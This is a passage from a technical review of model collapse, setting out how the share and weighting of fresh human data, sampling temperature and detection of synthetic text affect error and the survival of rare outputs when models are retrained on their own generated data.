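The slow rate at low human shares comes partly from keeping old synthetic data, which earlier and less accurate models produced. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a developer who throws each batch away after use but can always collect some fresh human data. Their model is a very simple language model that estimates the probability of each possible next word in a fixed context by counting. If *R*ₜ is the expected squared error in round *t*, *n*ₜ the batch size and *a*ₜ the human share, then

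Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ)R₀ + ((nₜ − 1)/nₜ)(1 − aₜ)²Rₜ₋₁.

The first term is the sampling error of the new batch, and the second is the error that the synthetic items carry over from the previous model.

If the batch size *n* and the human share stay constant, the error levels off. For large batches, it settles at 1.3 times the first model's error when half the data is human, 5.3 times when 10 percent is human, and about 50 times when 1 percent is human. With no fresh human data, it rises to *n* times the first model's error, at which point the model always produces the same word.

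If the batches keep growing, however slowly, the error falls to zero for any fixed human share. Growing batches also avoid the severe slowdown found under accumulation. If the human share is 10 percent and batch size grows with the square of the round number, the error stays at about 5.3 times the sampling error of the latest batch, according to the recurrence. Halving the error then takes about 2.8 times as much total data, including discarded data, compared with 32 times in the accumulating pool.

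So discarding old batches can work better than accumulating them, the reverse of the usual ranking, if a developer has a steady supply of new human data and can keep increasing the batch size. Accumulation still protects a developer who has no new human data.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also let the human share fall towards zero. They proved that the model still converges to the truth if the human shares have an infinite sum and the batches grow fast enough, for instance in proportion to t², where t is the round number. Shares of 1/√t and 1/t both qualify. This result fits Turgeman and Tirer's criterion, because a batch that replaces everything before it has a weight of 1, so the products in their sum equal the human shares.

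Simulations with 50 possible words and 200 rounds also matched the criterion. When the developer accumulated data and the human share fell as 1/t, where t is the round number, the model did not converge, even with batch sizes that grew as t² or t³.

A model that converges in the long run may still fail to improve in some rounds. Bakshi and Chakraborty's condition guarantees that each model improves on the last if every batch is more than 1/(a(2 − a)) times as large as the one before, where a is the human share. At a human share of 10 percent, each batch would have to be about 5.3 times as large as the previous one, which no developer could keep up for long. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so smaller increases may also work.

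A more general theorem in the same paper explains why fresh human data matters so much. If a synthetic batch contains no new information about the human source, then for any method of learning from that batch, some way of using the earlier data does at least as well. A developer's usual training method may not make the best use of the earlier data, so the theorem is compatible with Kazdan and colleagues' finding that a little synthetic data can help when human data is scarce.

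Bakshi and Chakraborty also retrained a small GPT-2 language model on film plots from Wikipedia. The model collapsed severely when trained only on synthetic plots. When data accumulated without fresh plots, it neither improved nor got much worse. It did improve in one loop with fresh plots, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. The paper's description of the fixed-share loop also implies a human share of 75 percent in one place and 25 percent in another. The experiment therefore suggests that fresh human data helps, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

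### What detecting synthetic data would gain

A developer who could recognise synthetic items could remove them or give them less weight. Turgeman and Tirer measure the value of perfect detection by comparing the number of human items in the unlabelled pool with the number that would give the same accuracy as the whole pool.

Removing the synthetic data has a limited benefit when humans produce most of each batch. The error multiples above imply that, in a large pool with a human share of 75 percent, removing it reduces error as much as having 1.5 times as much human data. At a human share of 60 percent, the equivalent is 3 times as much.

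When the human share is below one half, the gain grows without limit as the pool grows. In the simulations, the gain reached about 1,000 in a pool of a million items when the human share was between 5 and 10 percent. At 10 percent, such a pool contains about 100,000 human items, but the estimate of the mean is only about as accurate as one from 100 human items alone. The gain was smaller at a share of 1 percent because even a perfect detector would have fewer human items to recover.

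Real detectors make mistakes. Bakshi and Chakraborty consider one that wrongly rejects a fraction *e*₁ of human items and wrongly accepts a fraction *e*₂ of synthetic ones. The human share after filtering is

a(1 − e₁) / [a(1 − e₁) + (1 − a)e₂].

If the batch is 10 percent human and both error rates are 10 percent, the filtered batch is half human, though the developer keeps only 18 percent of the data. If only 1 percent of the batch is human, the same detector raises the human share to about 8 percent. Both error rates would have to fall to 1 percent for the filtered batch to be half human. A detector that guesses at random leaves the share unchanged and discards half the data.

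The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes do not depend on an item's content. A detector that tended to reject unusual human writing would change the distribution of the remaining human data as well as its share, and the model would converge to the wrong target.

Detection also gets harder as models improve. A detector's error rates on human and model items always add up to at least one minus the total variation distance between the human and model distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. If that distance is 0.1, even the best detector with equal error rates misclassifies 45 percent of human items and 45 percent of model items. Filtering with it raises a human share of 10 percent to only about 12 percent.

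Knowing the overall human share might help even without labels. If 10 percent of the data is human and there is no sampling noise, each new model in Bakshi and Chakraborty's loop moves only a tenth of the way from the previous estimate to the truth. They suggest correcting for this by dividing the movement by the estimated human share. At a 10 percent share, the correction would also multiply the sampling noise by ten, so it needs large batches. Estimating the share is also an unsolved problem.

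### What a Gaussian leaves out

The Gaussian models assume that the human data is itself Gaussian, so the model class contains the true distribution. Real generators cannot fit the human data exactly, and more data does not remove the resulting error. The calculations also assume perfect training and unbiased sampling. If the developer samples at a temperature below 1, the variance shrinks in every round even without sampling error.

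A share of human data that is large enough to restore a Gaussian may be too small to preserve a language model's rare outputs. A Gaussian's mean and variance determine its tails, so it can't lose rare values while the rest of the distribution stays intact, and recovering both parameters also recovers the tails. A language model can lose an uncommon phrase while its average error hardly changes, and it can relearn the phrase only if the phrase appears in its training data again.

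In these models, the human source never changes and is unaffected by generated text. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that generated text may influence how people write, so the human source could drift towards that text.

The rates apply to simple averages, and networks trained in practice may not follow them. Turgeman and Tirer's image generators broadly followed the predicted order, but when 25 percent of the data was human, the improvement stalled after several rounds, which the Gaussian theory does not predict.

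## How heavily to weight human data

In the pools described so far, every item counts equally in training. A developer who can tell human items from synthetic ones can instead weight the two groups differently, for instance by making the human half of a batch count for 60 percent of the training objective. The weight on human data that gives the lowest long-run error is usually far above the minimum needed to prevent collapse.

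### The golden ratio

He and colleagues study a loop in which the developer collects a new batch of human items each round, draws a batch from the latest model and discards everything older. Suppose the two batches are equal in size and the task is to estimate a mean. The developer averages each batch separately and combines the results:

new estimate = w × human average + (1 − w) × synthetic average.

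Let V be the expected squared error of one human batch's average. The synthetic average has the previous model's error, Eₜ₋₁, plus another V from its own sampling. These errors are uncorrelated, so

Eₜ = w²V + (1 − w)²(Eₜ₋₁ + V).

Each round passes on only a fraction (1 − w)² of the old error, so the total levels off. Setting Eₜ equal to Eₜ₋₁ gives the long-run error:

E = V × (w² + (1 − w)²) / (1 − (1 − w)²).

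The error is lowest when the weight on human data, *w*, satisfies *w*² + *w* = 1, so *w* is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error at that weight is also about 0.618 times *V*.

| Weight on human data | Long-run error, as a multiple of V |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 |
| 10% | 4.3 |
| 33.3% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.667 |
| 61.8% | 0.618 |
| 80% | 0.708 |
| 100% | 1 |

Any weight on human data between 1/3 and 1 beats training on the newest human batch alone. Equal weighting is only 8 percent worse than the optimum, so a developer with batches of equal size gains little by tuning the weight.

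Synthetic data helps here because it carries information about human batches the developer has discarded. A developer who kept all the human data from T rounds would do better still, with an error of V/T, which keeps falling as T grows. He and colleagues therefore attribute the floor in their formula to the limit on keeping data. They also show that a developer who knows the number of rounds in advance and generates enough synthetic data can choose a weight that reduces the error to roughly V × (log T)/T.

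The minimum safe weight for human data is much lower. For the mean, any weight above zero keeps the error finite, and larger batches shrink that error towards zero. The covariance needs more than a minimal weight, because drawing *m* synthetic items multiplies the variance by a random factor whose square averages (m + 1)/(m − 1). If w is the weight on human data, the expected squared error stays finite only when (1 − w)² times that average is below 1. This requires a weight above about 1/m, or 1 percent with 100 synthetic items. Weighting all items equally always meets this requirement if each round includes at least two human items.

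### Unequal batches and other models

Let *k* be the number of human items per synthetic item, which is 1/λ. He and colleagues' general formula for the long-run error is

V × (w² + k(1 − w)²) / (1 − (1 − w)²),

and the best weight is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2.

As before, the error at the best weight is *w* times V. If the developer counts every item equally, the weight on human data is the human share, *a*, and the error is V/(2 − a).

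| Human share of the round's data | Best weight on human data | Error at the best weight | Error when all items count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 43% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 28% | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The best weight for human data is always larger than its share of the dataset, and the difference matters most when human data is scarce. When human data makes up 1 percent of the dataset, using the best weight cuts the error to about a fifth of what it would be if every example counted equally.

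The errors fall down the table only because the human batch stays the same size while the developer adds more synthetic items. If the total is fixed instead, a lower human share makes V larger because there are fewer human items. Bakshi and Chakraborty found that with a 10 percent human share, the error is 5.3 times that of an all-human batch. The 0.53 in the table describes the same loop, but compares its error with that of the human tenth alone.

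The formula also holds for generalised linear models when the batches are large and the developer knows how the inputs are distributed. For a model that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and resamples stored data points, He and colleagues obtain the same best weight. Their measure of error for that model reaches its maximum of one sixth as the weight on human data falls to zero.

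One test of the weight used the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records of people's work, education and income. One model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and another reproduced the distribution of job type, education and marital status. After 100 rounds with equal batches of human and synthetic data, the error was lowest when the human data had a weight near 0.618. The income model's error was measured against "true" parameters that came from fitting the same kind of model to the whole dataset, so the test left out any error caused by the model being too simple for the data.

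Weighting the two kinds of data differently requires reliable labels showing which items are human and which are synthetic. He et al. suggest using watermarks and detectors, but acknowledge that these may fail on data scraped from the web.

### Models with more parameters than examples

The golden ratio reappears when a model has more parameters than training examples, as many neural networks do. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) studies this case for linear regression. Each round, the human source and the latest model both label the same fixed set of inputs, and the developer trains the next model on a weighted average of the two labels.

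Many parameter settings then fit the training labels exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation selects the one with the smallest parameters, and gradient-based training of simple models tends to reach the same one. Garg and colleagues prove that *w* affects only the error from noisy labels, through the equal-batch formula above, so the best weight is again 0.618. The rest of the error comes from directions that the inputs do not cover, and no mixture of labels can remove it.

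If the developer can choose a new weight each round, the best sequence is 2/3, 5/8, 13/21 and so on. These are ratios of Fibonacci numbers and soon come very close to 0.618. The long-run error is no lower than with a constant weight.

Ridge regression penalizes large parameters, which shrinks every fit towards zero. The synthetic labels come from a fit that has already been shrunk, and the next fit shrinks them further. In Garg and colleagues' formula, a loop with human weight *w* ends up with the same bias as a single fit to human labels with a penalty 1/*w* times as strong, so halving the human weight doubles the effective penalty.

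They prove that the best weight on human data for ridge regression is at least one half in three standard families of problems. It approaches 0.618 as the penalty vanishes and 1 as the penalty grows, and it can come close to one half when the labels are very noisy. A developer who chooses 30 percent gets a less accurate model than the best weight would give but does not cause a collapse, because any weight above zero keeps the error finite.

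If the human labels never change, the best weight for them is 1, which means leaving out the synthetic labels. At a weight of one half, the synthetic labels raise the noise part of the error by a third. This fits He and colleagues' point that a fixed dataset limits what the model can learn, however many times it is retrained.

### Where a fixed human share is not enough

Collapse is unavoidable in Garg and colleagues' main setting only when the human weight is zero. But they also found a loop that diverges with half its data human. In this version, the human source labels one set of new inputs, the model labels another set of the same size, and the developer fits both sets exactly. If γ is the number of parameters per human example, each round multiplies the inherited squared error by at least

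(γ − 1) / (γ(γ − 2)).

This number is above 1 whenever γ is between 2 and about 2.62. With 1,000 human examples, 1,000 synthetic ones and 2,200 parameters, the inherited error grows 2.7-fold every round. With 3,000 parameters, it shrinks to two thirds of its size every round. The error grows in the first case because the two sets of labels follow different rules, and a model with barely enough parameters to fit both must give them large, erratic values. The stability theorem does not rule out this divergence, because a model with more parameters than examples has a likelihood that is flat in some directions, and the theorem does not cover such models.

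*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies an accumulating pool that starts with human labels and then receives an unmarked mixture of human and model labels. When the task is to estimate a mean, the error keeps falling for any fixed human share, with the same slowdown below one half that Turgeman and Tirer found. In classification, the standard method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the pool. With this method, the error can stall above zero if more than half of the new labels come from the previous model, even when the task is only to find a cut-off point on a line.

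Each human item shifts an average a little, but this kind of classifier picks the rule with the fewest apparent errors. When most labels repeat an old mistake, the classifier repeats it too. Amin and colleagues construct other algorithms that converge to the right rule however contaminated the data is, but they don't consider how much computation these algorithms need.

They also show that equal weighting is not always best for estimating the mean, even if the developer cannot label individual items. When nearly all later data is synthetic, giving extra weight to the first batch, which is entirely human, helps. With no fresh human data, using only that batch avoids the 64 percent increase in error that accumulation eventually causes.

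### "Strong model collapse"

The most pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024). In *Strong Model Collapse*, they conclude that a larger training set generally does not produce a better model unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. They argue that even 1 percent of synthetic data can be too much.

In their regression model, one rule produces the human labels and a slightly different rule produces the synthetic ones. Let c² be the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions, σ² the variance of the noise in the labels, *d* the number of parameters and *n* the total number of examples. If *n* is much larger than *d*, a model trained on the mixture has a test error of about

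σ²d/n + (1 − a)²c².

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which disappears as the dataset grows. The second remains because, even with unlimited data, the model learns a blend of the human and synthetic rules. This blend lies a fraction 1 − a of the way from the human rule to the synthetic one, and the second term is the square of its distance from the human rule.

At a synthetic share of 1 percent, this floor is a ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² both equal 1, the sampling error stays above the floor until the developer has 10,000 examples per parameter. That number falls to 100 at a synthetic share of 10 percent and to four at 50 percent. So the 1 percent claim is correct as the amount of data grows without limit, but the harm may be too small to notice in a dataset of practical size.

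Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained small networks on mixtures of original labels and noisy labels from another network. As the synthetic share rose, extra data helped less and eventually stopped helping. The effect faded only as that share approached zero.

They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on short children's stories, had it write new versions from the same prompts, and trained further models on mixtures of the two. Another language model had written the original stories, so this experiment contained no human writing either. Even moderate amounts of GPT-2's text slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expect the improvement to level off eventually, but for these mixtures they report only the slowdown, which is weaker evidence than the plateau on MNIST.

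Reweighting doesn't remove the error floor, because any fixed weight on the synthetic data leaves some of the difference between the two rules in the model. The best weight on synthetic data therefore tends to zero as human data becomes plentiful. Dohmatob and colleagues had more success with a scheme based on Ferbach and colleagues' work, in which each new model replaces the old generator and the developer mixes its output with human data again. Under this scheme, the error falls at the normal rate as data is added. They doubt it is practical, because it needs many rounds of training, plenty of human data and reliable labels for both kinds of data.

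### Reconciling the results

Much of the conflict with the more hopeful papers comes from researchers asking different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data improves on the first model. Without fresh human data, the error in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulating pool stays bounded, but enlarging the pool never improves on the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise forecast that, on a larger scale, models trained on accumulating data will avoid catastrophic or endlessly rising error, but that synthetic data may change how much a model gains from more data.

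The difference in question does not explain everything, since some of the hopeful results also have error falling as data grows. The results also differ in how they model the source of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues' main theorem covers a single round of training, with a generator that stays equally inaccurate however much data the developer collects. An appendix to their paper shows that if the generator is itself a regression model fitted to n₀ human examples, c² is about σ²d/n₀ when n₀ is much larger than d. The floor therefore stays fixed if n₀ does, but if the developer trains the generator on more data as well, the floor falls at the same rate as the sampling error, and more data continues to help.

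Repeated retraining has a similar effect. Each new generator's c² is the previous model's test error, so in the long run the error settles at

(σ²d/n) / (1 − (1 − a)²).

Bakshi and Chakraborty's retraining loop settles at the same level when batches are large, and He and colleagues' loop does so when all items are weighted equally. *Strong Model Collapse* is therefore consistent with these more hopeful results once the generator improves from round to round. If the human share falls to zero, the error in Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis grows by a constant amount each round, as it does when new outputs replace the old data.

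One experimental result seems to contradict this. Dohmatob and colleagues ran the repeated scheme five times with half the data human, and the final model was worse than one trained on the human half alone. The formula implies an error one third lower than the human-only model's, but it applies when each round uses new human data. Reusing the same human examples in every round would produce the observed result, because the synthetic data would then add noise and no information.

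*Model non-collapse* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from *Strong Model Collapse* for discrete distributions, such as the probabilities of a fixed set of words. It compares the lowest error that any method can guarantee with and without synthetic data. If the human share stays above some positive level, error falls with more data at the usual rate. If the human share shrinks to zero, however gradually, error falls more slowly. The slowdown that Turgeman and Tirer found below a human share of one half may therefore come from counting every item equally, in which case a better method could avoid it.

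A fixed source of synthetic data can still be useful if it is accurate enough. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives an upper limit on the error when a developer adds synthetic items to a fixed human dataset and weights every item equally. That limit is lowest with as much synthetic data as possible if the source is close enough to the human distribution, and with none if it is not. An intermediate amount is best only when the computing budget is limited.

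The type of synthetic text made a large difference in a much bigger experiment at Meta. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. They generated the synthetic text with a separate model and trained for only one round, so they tested the effect of a fixed source rather than a retraining loop.

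The generator produced some of the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages. With large amounts of data, training on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on natural text alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent. The researchers found no sign of collapse at the scales they could measure or project.

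Textbook-style passages, which the generator wrote from scratch, did worse than rephrased text. A mixture with one third textbook text overtook natural text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds never did. Kang and colleagues say the textbook mixtures show the pattern that *Strong Model Collapse* predicts. Rephrased text keeps much of the content of the human original, which may explain why it did less harm.

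*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related pattern in AI agents trained by trial and error. It compared three ways of generating synthetic data and measured how much of each an agent could use before its success rate fell 5 percent below that of an agent trained only on real data. The faster the synthetic data drifted from the real data, the less of it the agent could use. For one method, AutoPlay, the limit was a little over three synthetic items per real one, so about a quarter of the data was real.

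## Rare outputs and low-temperature sampling

Unlike a Gaussian, a language model can lose a rare output while keeping the common ones. The simplest model with this property is a categorical one, which chooses from a fixed list of answers, each with its own probability. A rare answer can disappear because a batch happens to contain too few examples of it, or because the developer samples at a low temperature, which makes the model produce the answer less often than it learned to.

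### Losing an answer by chance

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, study a counting model like Bakshi and Chakraborty's, which gives each possible next word a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If each model trains only on *n* words generated by the previous one, any word missing from that sample gets a probability of zero and can never return. Eventually only one word remains, which the researchers call total collapse.

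The chance that a word ends up as the only one left equals its original probability. An answer that 5 percent of people give therefore has a 5 percent chance of replacing all the others and a 95 percent chance of disappearing. With two answers and batches of 100, the paper's formulas put the expected time to total collapse between 20 and about 940 rounds. Its simulations suggest that this time grows roughly in proportion to batch size, as the lower bound does. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurs in the original corpus, so a word that occurs 1,000 times should last about 100 times as long as one that occurs ten times.

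Human data prevents total collapse because it brings the rare words back in every round. Seddik and colleagues add the same *N* human items to each round's *n* synthetic ones, which all come from the latest model. They then limit how far later models can drift from the first one, measuring drift as the sum of the absolute differences between the words' probabilities. For a vocabulary of *s* words, their condition for keeping the expected drift below ε is roughly

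n ≤ 0.85 × ln(0.27 × Nε/s),

provided that the vocabulary is large compared with *n*. With 65 possible characters, a million human items and a permitted drift of 0.1, the formula allows five synthetic items. Each tenfold increase in human data makes room for only two more. Seddik's group conclude that the amount of synthetic data should be exponentially smaller than the amount of human data, which is one origin of the answer "nearly all of it".

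This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the same counting model, each round takes the existing squared drift, adds new sampling error of at most 1/n, and multiplies the total by the square of the synthetic fraction. The expected squared drift therefore never exceeds

n / (N(N + 2n)),

which is below 1/(2N) however large *n* becomes. In the example with a million human items, the expected sum of absolute differences stays below 0.006, even if synthetic items outnumber human ones a thousand to one. The logarithm in the published condition comes from a general inequality about sampled frequencies, which gives a limit that grows exponentially with *n*. The actual drift levels off. Another theorem in the paper points the same way: when human data is plentiful, the model becomes hardly more concentrated on a few words even if synthetic data far outnumbers it.

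A retrained model can stay close to the first model and still differ from the human source, because the developer reuses one human dataset and a word missing from it stays missing. A word that makes up one in *N* of the source's output has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a dataset of *N* items.

Seddik and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2-style network on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and used the trained network as the source of the original data. Later networks drifted further from the first in every round when trained only on synthetic text, but stayed stable when the training set also included original data. In a separate simulation, each counting model trained on ten items drawn at random from the original data and the output of all earlier models. Only one of 100 runs collapsed to a single word within 500 rounds.

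### Temperature in a growing pool

All these results assume that the developer samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) points out that existing analyses of accumulation make the same assumption in their language-model experiments, although developers almost never use that temperature in practice.

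Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, studied other temperatures. The group, based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), write the temperature adjustment as a function τ. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

τ(p)ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

If there are two possible answers and a model gives one a probability of 5 percent, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produces that answer only 1.5 percent of the time.

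In the 2024 loop, the developer adds each output to a growing pool and retrains on the whole pool. At T = 1, the probabilities drift by a limited amount if training errors average out. Below 1, a single answer almost always takes over eventually if training is accurate. Above 1, the answers become more equally likely, except for any that remain stuck near zero. Even a temperature slightly above or below 1 eventually has these effects.

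Accumulation therefore limits the harm from sampling error but doesn't protect against low temperature. In the two-answer case at T = 0.7, with no sampling noise or fresh human data, the rare answer's share of the pool halves by the time the pool is 2.5 times its original size.

*Dreaming Learning* proposes a countermeasure that needs no extra human data. The developer also trains on synthetic sequences sampled at a temperature above 1, which stops the model's probabilities from approaching zero.

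Fresh human data counteracts the sharpening too. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, analyse a pool that receives μ new human items for every new synthetic one, so the human share of each new batch is a = μ/(1 + μ). If *h* is the human distribution, and training is accurate, the loop comes to rest where

p = a·h + (1 − a)·τ(p).

The resting points are the same if the developer discards each batch after use, although the loop then reaches them much sooner.

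### An answer that 5 percent of people give

Solving this equation for two answers shows how much of the rare answer survives. The figures below are illustrative, not experimental, and apply when 5 percent of people give the rare answer, batches are unlimited, and the first model matches the human distribution exactly.

| Human share of each new batch | T = 0.7 | T = 0.9 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
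| 10% | 0.55% | 1.1% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 5% | 5.3% |

The loop is stable in every case, but it settles at the human figure only when T = 1. At T = 0.7 and a human share of 10 percent, if each batch replaces the last, the model's probability for the rare answer falls from 5 percent to 1.8 percent in one round and 0.8 percent in two. It settles at 0.55 percent, nearly nine tenths below the human figure. Near that level, each round removes about 86 percent of any small deviation from it.

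At this temperature the synthetic data contains very little of the rare answer, so most of its remaining occurrences come directly from the human data. The answer's frequency is therefore close to its original frequency multiplied by the human share. Keeping it at 4 percent requires a human share of about 75 percent, and 4.5 percent requires about 87 percent.

Some common sampling methods go further and remove unlikely outputs. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable outputs whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95 percent, it would never produce the rare answer, and that answer's share would settle at exactly *a* times 5 percent. At a 10 percent human share that is 0.5 percent, only slightly worse than the result at T = 0.7.

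The table gives the model's learned probabilities. If users also sample at a temperature of 0.7, a model that has settled at 0.55 percent gives the rare answer in only 0.06 percent of its outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes such outputs as effectively absent, because a feasible number of samples may not include any. Here, a batch of 1,000 outputs has a 55 percent chance of not containing the rare answer.

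When the human share is low, the loop's final state can depend on the first model. The two-answer loop has only one resting point when the human share is above 1 − T, which is 30 percent here. At a human share of 10 percent, it has a second stable resting point, where the model gives the rare answer about 75 percent of the time. The loop reaches that point only if the first model already gives the rare answer a probability above roughly 73 percent, which would be very inaccurate.

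Language models also apply temperature to each token, not to whole answers. The two are equivalent if each answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no". But suppose that people express the common answer in 95 equally frequent ways, each with a different first word, while everyone who gives the rare answer starts with the same word. That word has a probability of 5 percent, and each of the others has 1 percent. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the rare answer from 5 to 9.5 percent. Low temperature favours common wordings, so its effect on a minority opinion depends partly on how people phrase it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also shows that raising the temperature token by token can make whole sequences less diverse, which can't happen when the adjustment applies to entire sequences.

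Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how temperature affected two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. In each round, a model wrote continuations of human-written Wikipedia passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on those continuations. After nine rounds at a temperature of 0.9, a score for phrase variety within each text had fallen by about 70 percent in both models. At a temperature of 1, the score rose slightly.

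But sampling at temperature 1 did not always preserve quality. GPT-2's text drifted far from human text, while SmolLM2's stayed fairly close. The variety score measures repeated phrases, so it cannot show whether rare opinions survive. A later section covers tests that check for this by looking for lost political extremes. Selection by raters, also discussed later, can favour common outputs as low temperature does.

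### Measuring distance when there are many answers

The 2026 UCLA paper aims to calculate how much human data guarantees that the loop reaches its resting point. Bahman Gharesifard and Paulo Tabuada, two of its authors, had derived a bound in 2025 using Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between probabilities. The new paper argues that this measure understates error when there are many possible answers.

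Suppose a question has *n* possible answers. People's answers are spread evenly over the first half of them, and the model's are spread evenly over the second half. The two distributions don't overlap, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 answers and 0.02 for 10,000. With 10,000 answers, a guarantee that the model stays within 0.02 of the human distribution would therefore still allow it to give only answers that people never give.

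Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher–Rao distance instead:

d(p, q) = arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

If two distributions do not overlap, the sum is zero and the distance is π/2, or about 1.57, however many answers there are. Fisher–Rao distance also gives more weight to changes in rare answers. With two answers, a fall from 5 percent to 0.55 percent is a distance of 0.151, while the same 4.45-point fall from 50 percent is a distance of 0.045. The Euclidean distance is the same for both.

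Let δ be the human probability of the rarest answer, and θ its probability at the resting point, assuming that it is also the rarest there. With no training error, their theorem guarantees convergence if μ, the number of human items per synthetic one, is at least about

2 / (Tδθ).

If the rarest answer has a probability of 5 percent and T = 1, this is 2/(0.05 × 0.05), or 800 human items per synthetic one, so the human share would have to be 99.9 percent. In the same case, the 2025 formula would require a ratio above 20, or a human share of about 95 percent.

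Neither figure is close to what the loop needs. At T = 1, the loop converges with any positive ratio of human to synthetic items, as the Gaussian mean does. At T = 0.7, the new condition requires about 1,140 human items per synthetic one, but the loop in the table is stable with one human item for every nine synthetic ones.

The requirement grows rapidly with the number of answers. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rarest token has a probability of at most 1 in 50,000. At T = 1, the theorem therefore requires at least five billion human items for each synthetic one, so it gives no practical guidance for a language model.

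### How the guarantee becomes so loose

The proof tracks *V*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those at the resting point. New synthetic data can increase *V*, while the dilution of old data and the addition of human data reduce it. At T = 1, the effects of new synthetic data and dilution cancel exactly, leaving only the effect of the human data, which reduces *V* for any positive μ.

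The proof does not use this cancellation, because it has to cover every temperature and every distribution. Instead, it sets an upper limit on the push in two steps. One step divides by the rarest answer's probability at the resting point, which gives a factor of 20 in the 5 percent example. The other converts the result back into a multiple of *V* by doubling it and dividing by the lowest probability the loop can reach, which gives a factor of about 40. Together they give a limit of about 800 times *V*. The theorem requires enough human data to outweigh a push of that size, although the actual push near the resting point is only about twice *V*.

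Bertrand and colleagues' stability proof also fails to use a cancellation, but the effect is larger here because the proof divides by a small probability twice. Making the rarest answer ten times rarer therefore multiplies the required ratio by 100.

Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than the Euclidean analysis implied. For the error to fall in proportion to 1/n, where *n* is the number of answers, the Euclidean bound requires a ratio proportional to *n*, while the new bound requires one that grows slightly faster than n^2.5. With ten times as many answers, the first ratio grows tenfold and the second more than 300-fold. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so less human data might be enough.

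### Predicting the loss from a single round

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) estimates the risk to rare outputs by measuring how a particular model learns. Each round of retraining uses 128 items, some of them fresh human data and the rest generated by the latest model. A run fails if, after six rounds, the model gives the most typical examples of a rare category less than half their original probability.

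Running the full loop hundreds of times for every possible human share would take a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues first run a small number of loops to collect realistic training sets. They then train many separate models for one round each and record how the number of rare items in a training set affects how often the new model produces them. Ordinary sampling probabilities give the chance that the next training set will contain a given number of rare items. They combine these two pieces and repeat the calculation for six rounds to get the risk of failure. They fix their forecasts before running the full loops that test them.

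The method was tested on ten kinds of generator that produced points on a plane. For nine of them, the predicted risk differed from the observed risk by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The exception was a standard DDIM, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, where the average error was 16.4 points. Its output changed from round to round in a way that could not be seen in single rounds, and by the sixth round 47 percent of its rare-side points were outliers. Cutting the sampling process short reduced the error to 4.9 points.

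The researchers also used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common category and bags as the rare one. They counted a bag as typical if a classifier scored it at least as highly as the median real bag. The table shows the results when bags made up 20 percent of the human data. In two of the four settings, they added random noise to the generator's internal codes for the synthetic images before retraining.

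| Human share of each round | Noise added | Predicted risk of failure | Observed risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | No | 35% | 42% |
| 56% | No | 11% | 9% |
| 56% | Yes | 35% | 35% |
| 88% | Yes | 10% | 8% |

More human data reduced the risk of failure, but the noise roughly quadrupled that risk at a human share of 56 percent. The risk was higher for rarer categories. In another 16 settings without noise, bags made up 1.25 to 12.5 percent of the human data, and the human share ranged from 12.5 to 59 percent. The risk of failure exceeded 20 percent in 15 of the 16.

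The total number of bags could hide the loss of typical ones. With 56 percent human data and noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original frequency, compared with 82 percent without noise. The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier mistook for bags, and it made real bags less typical.

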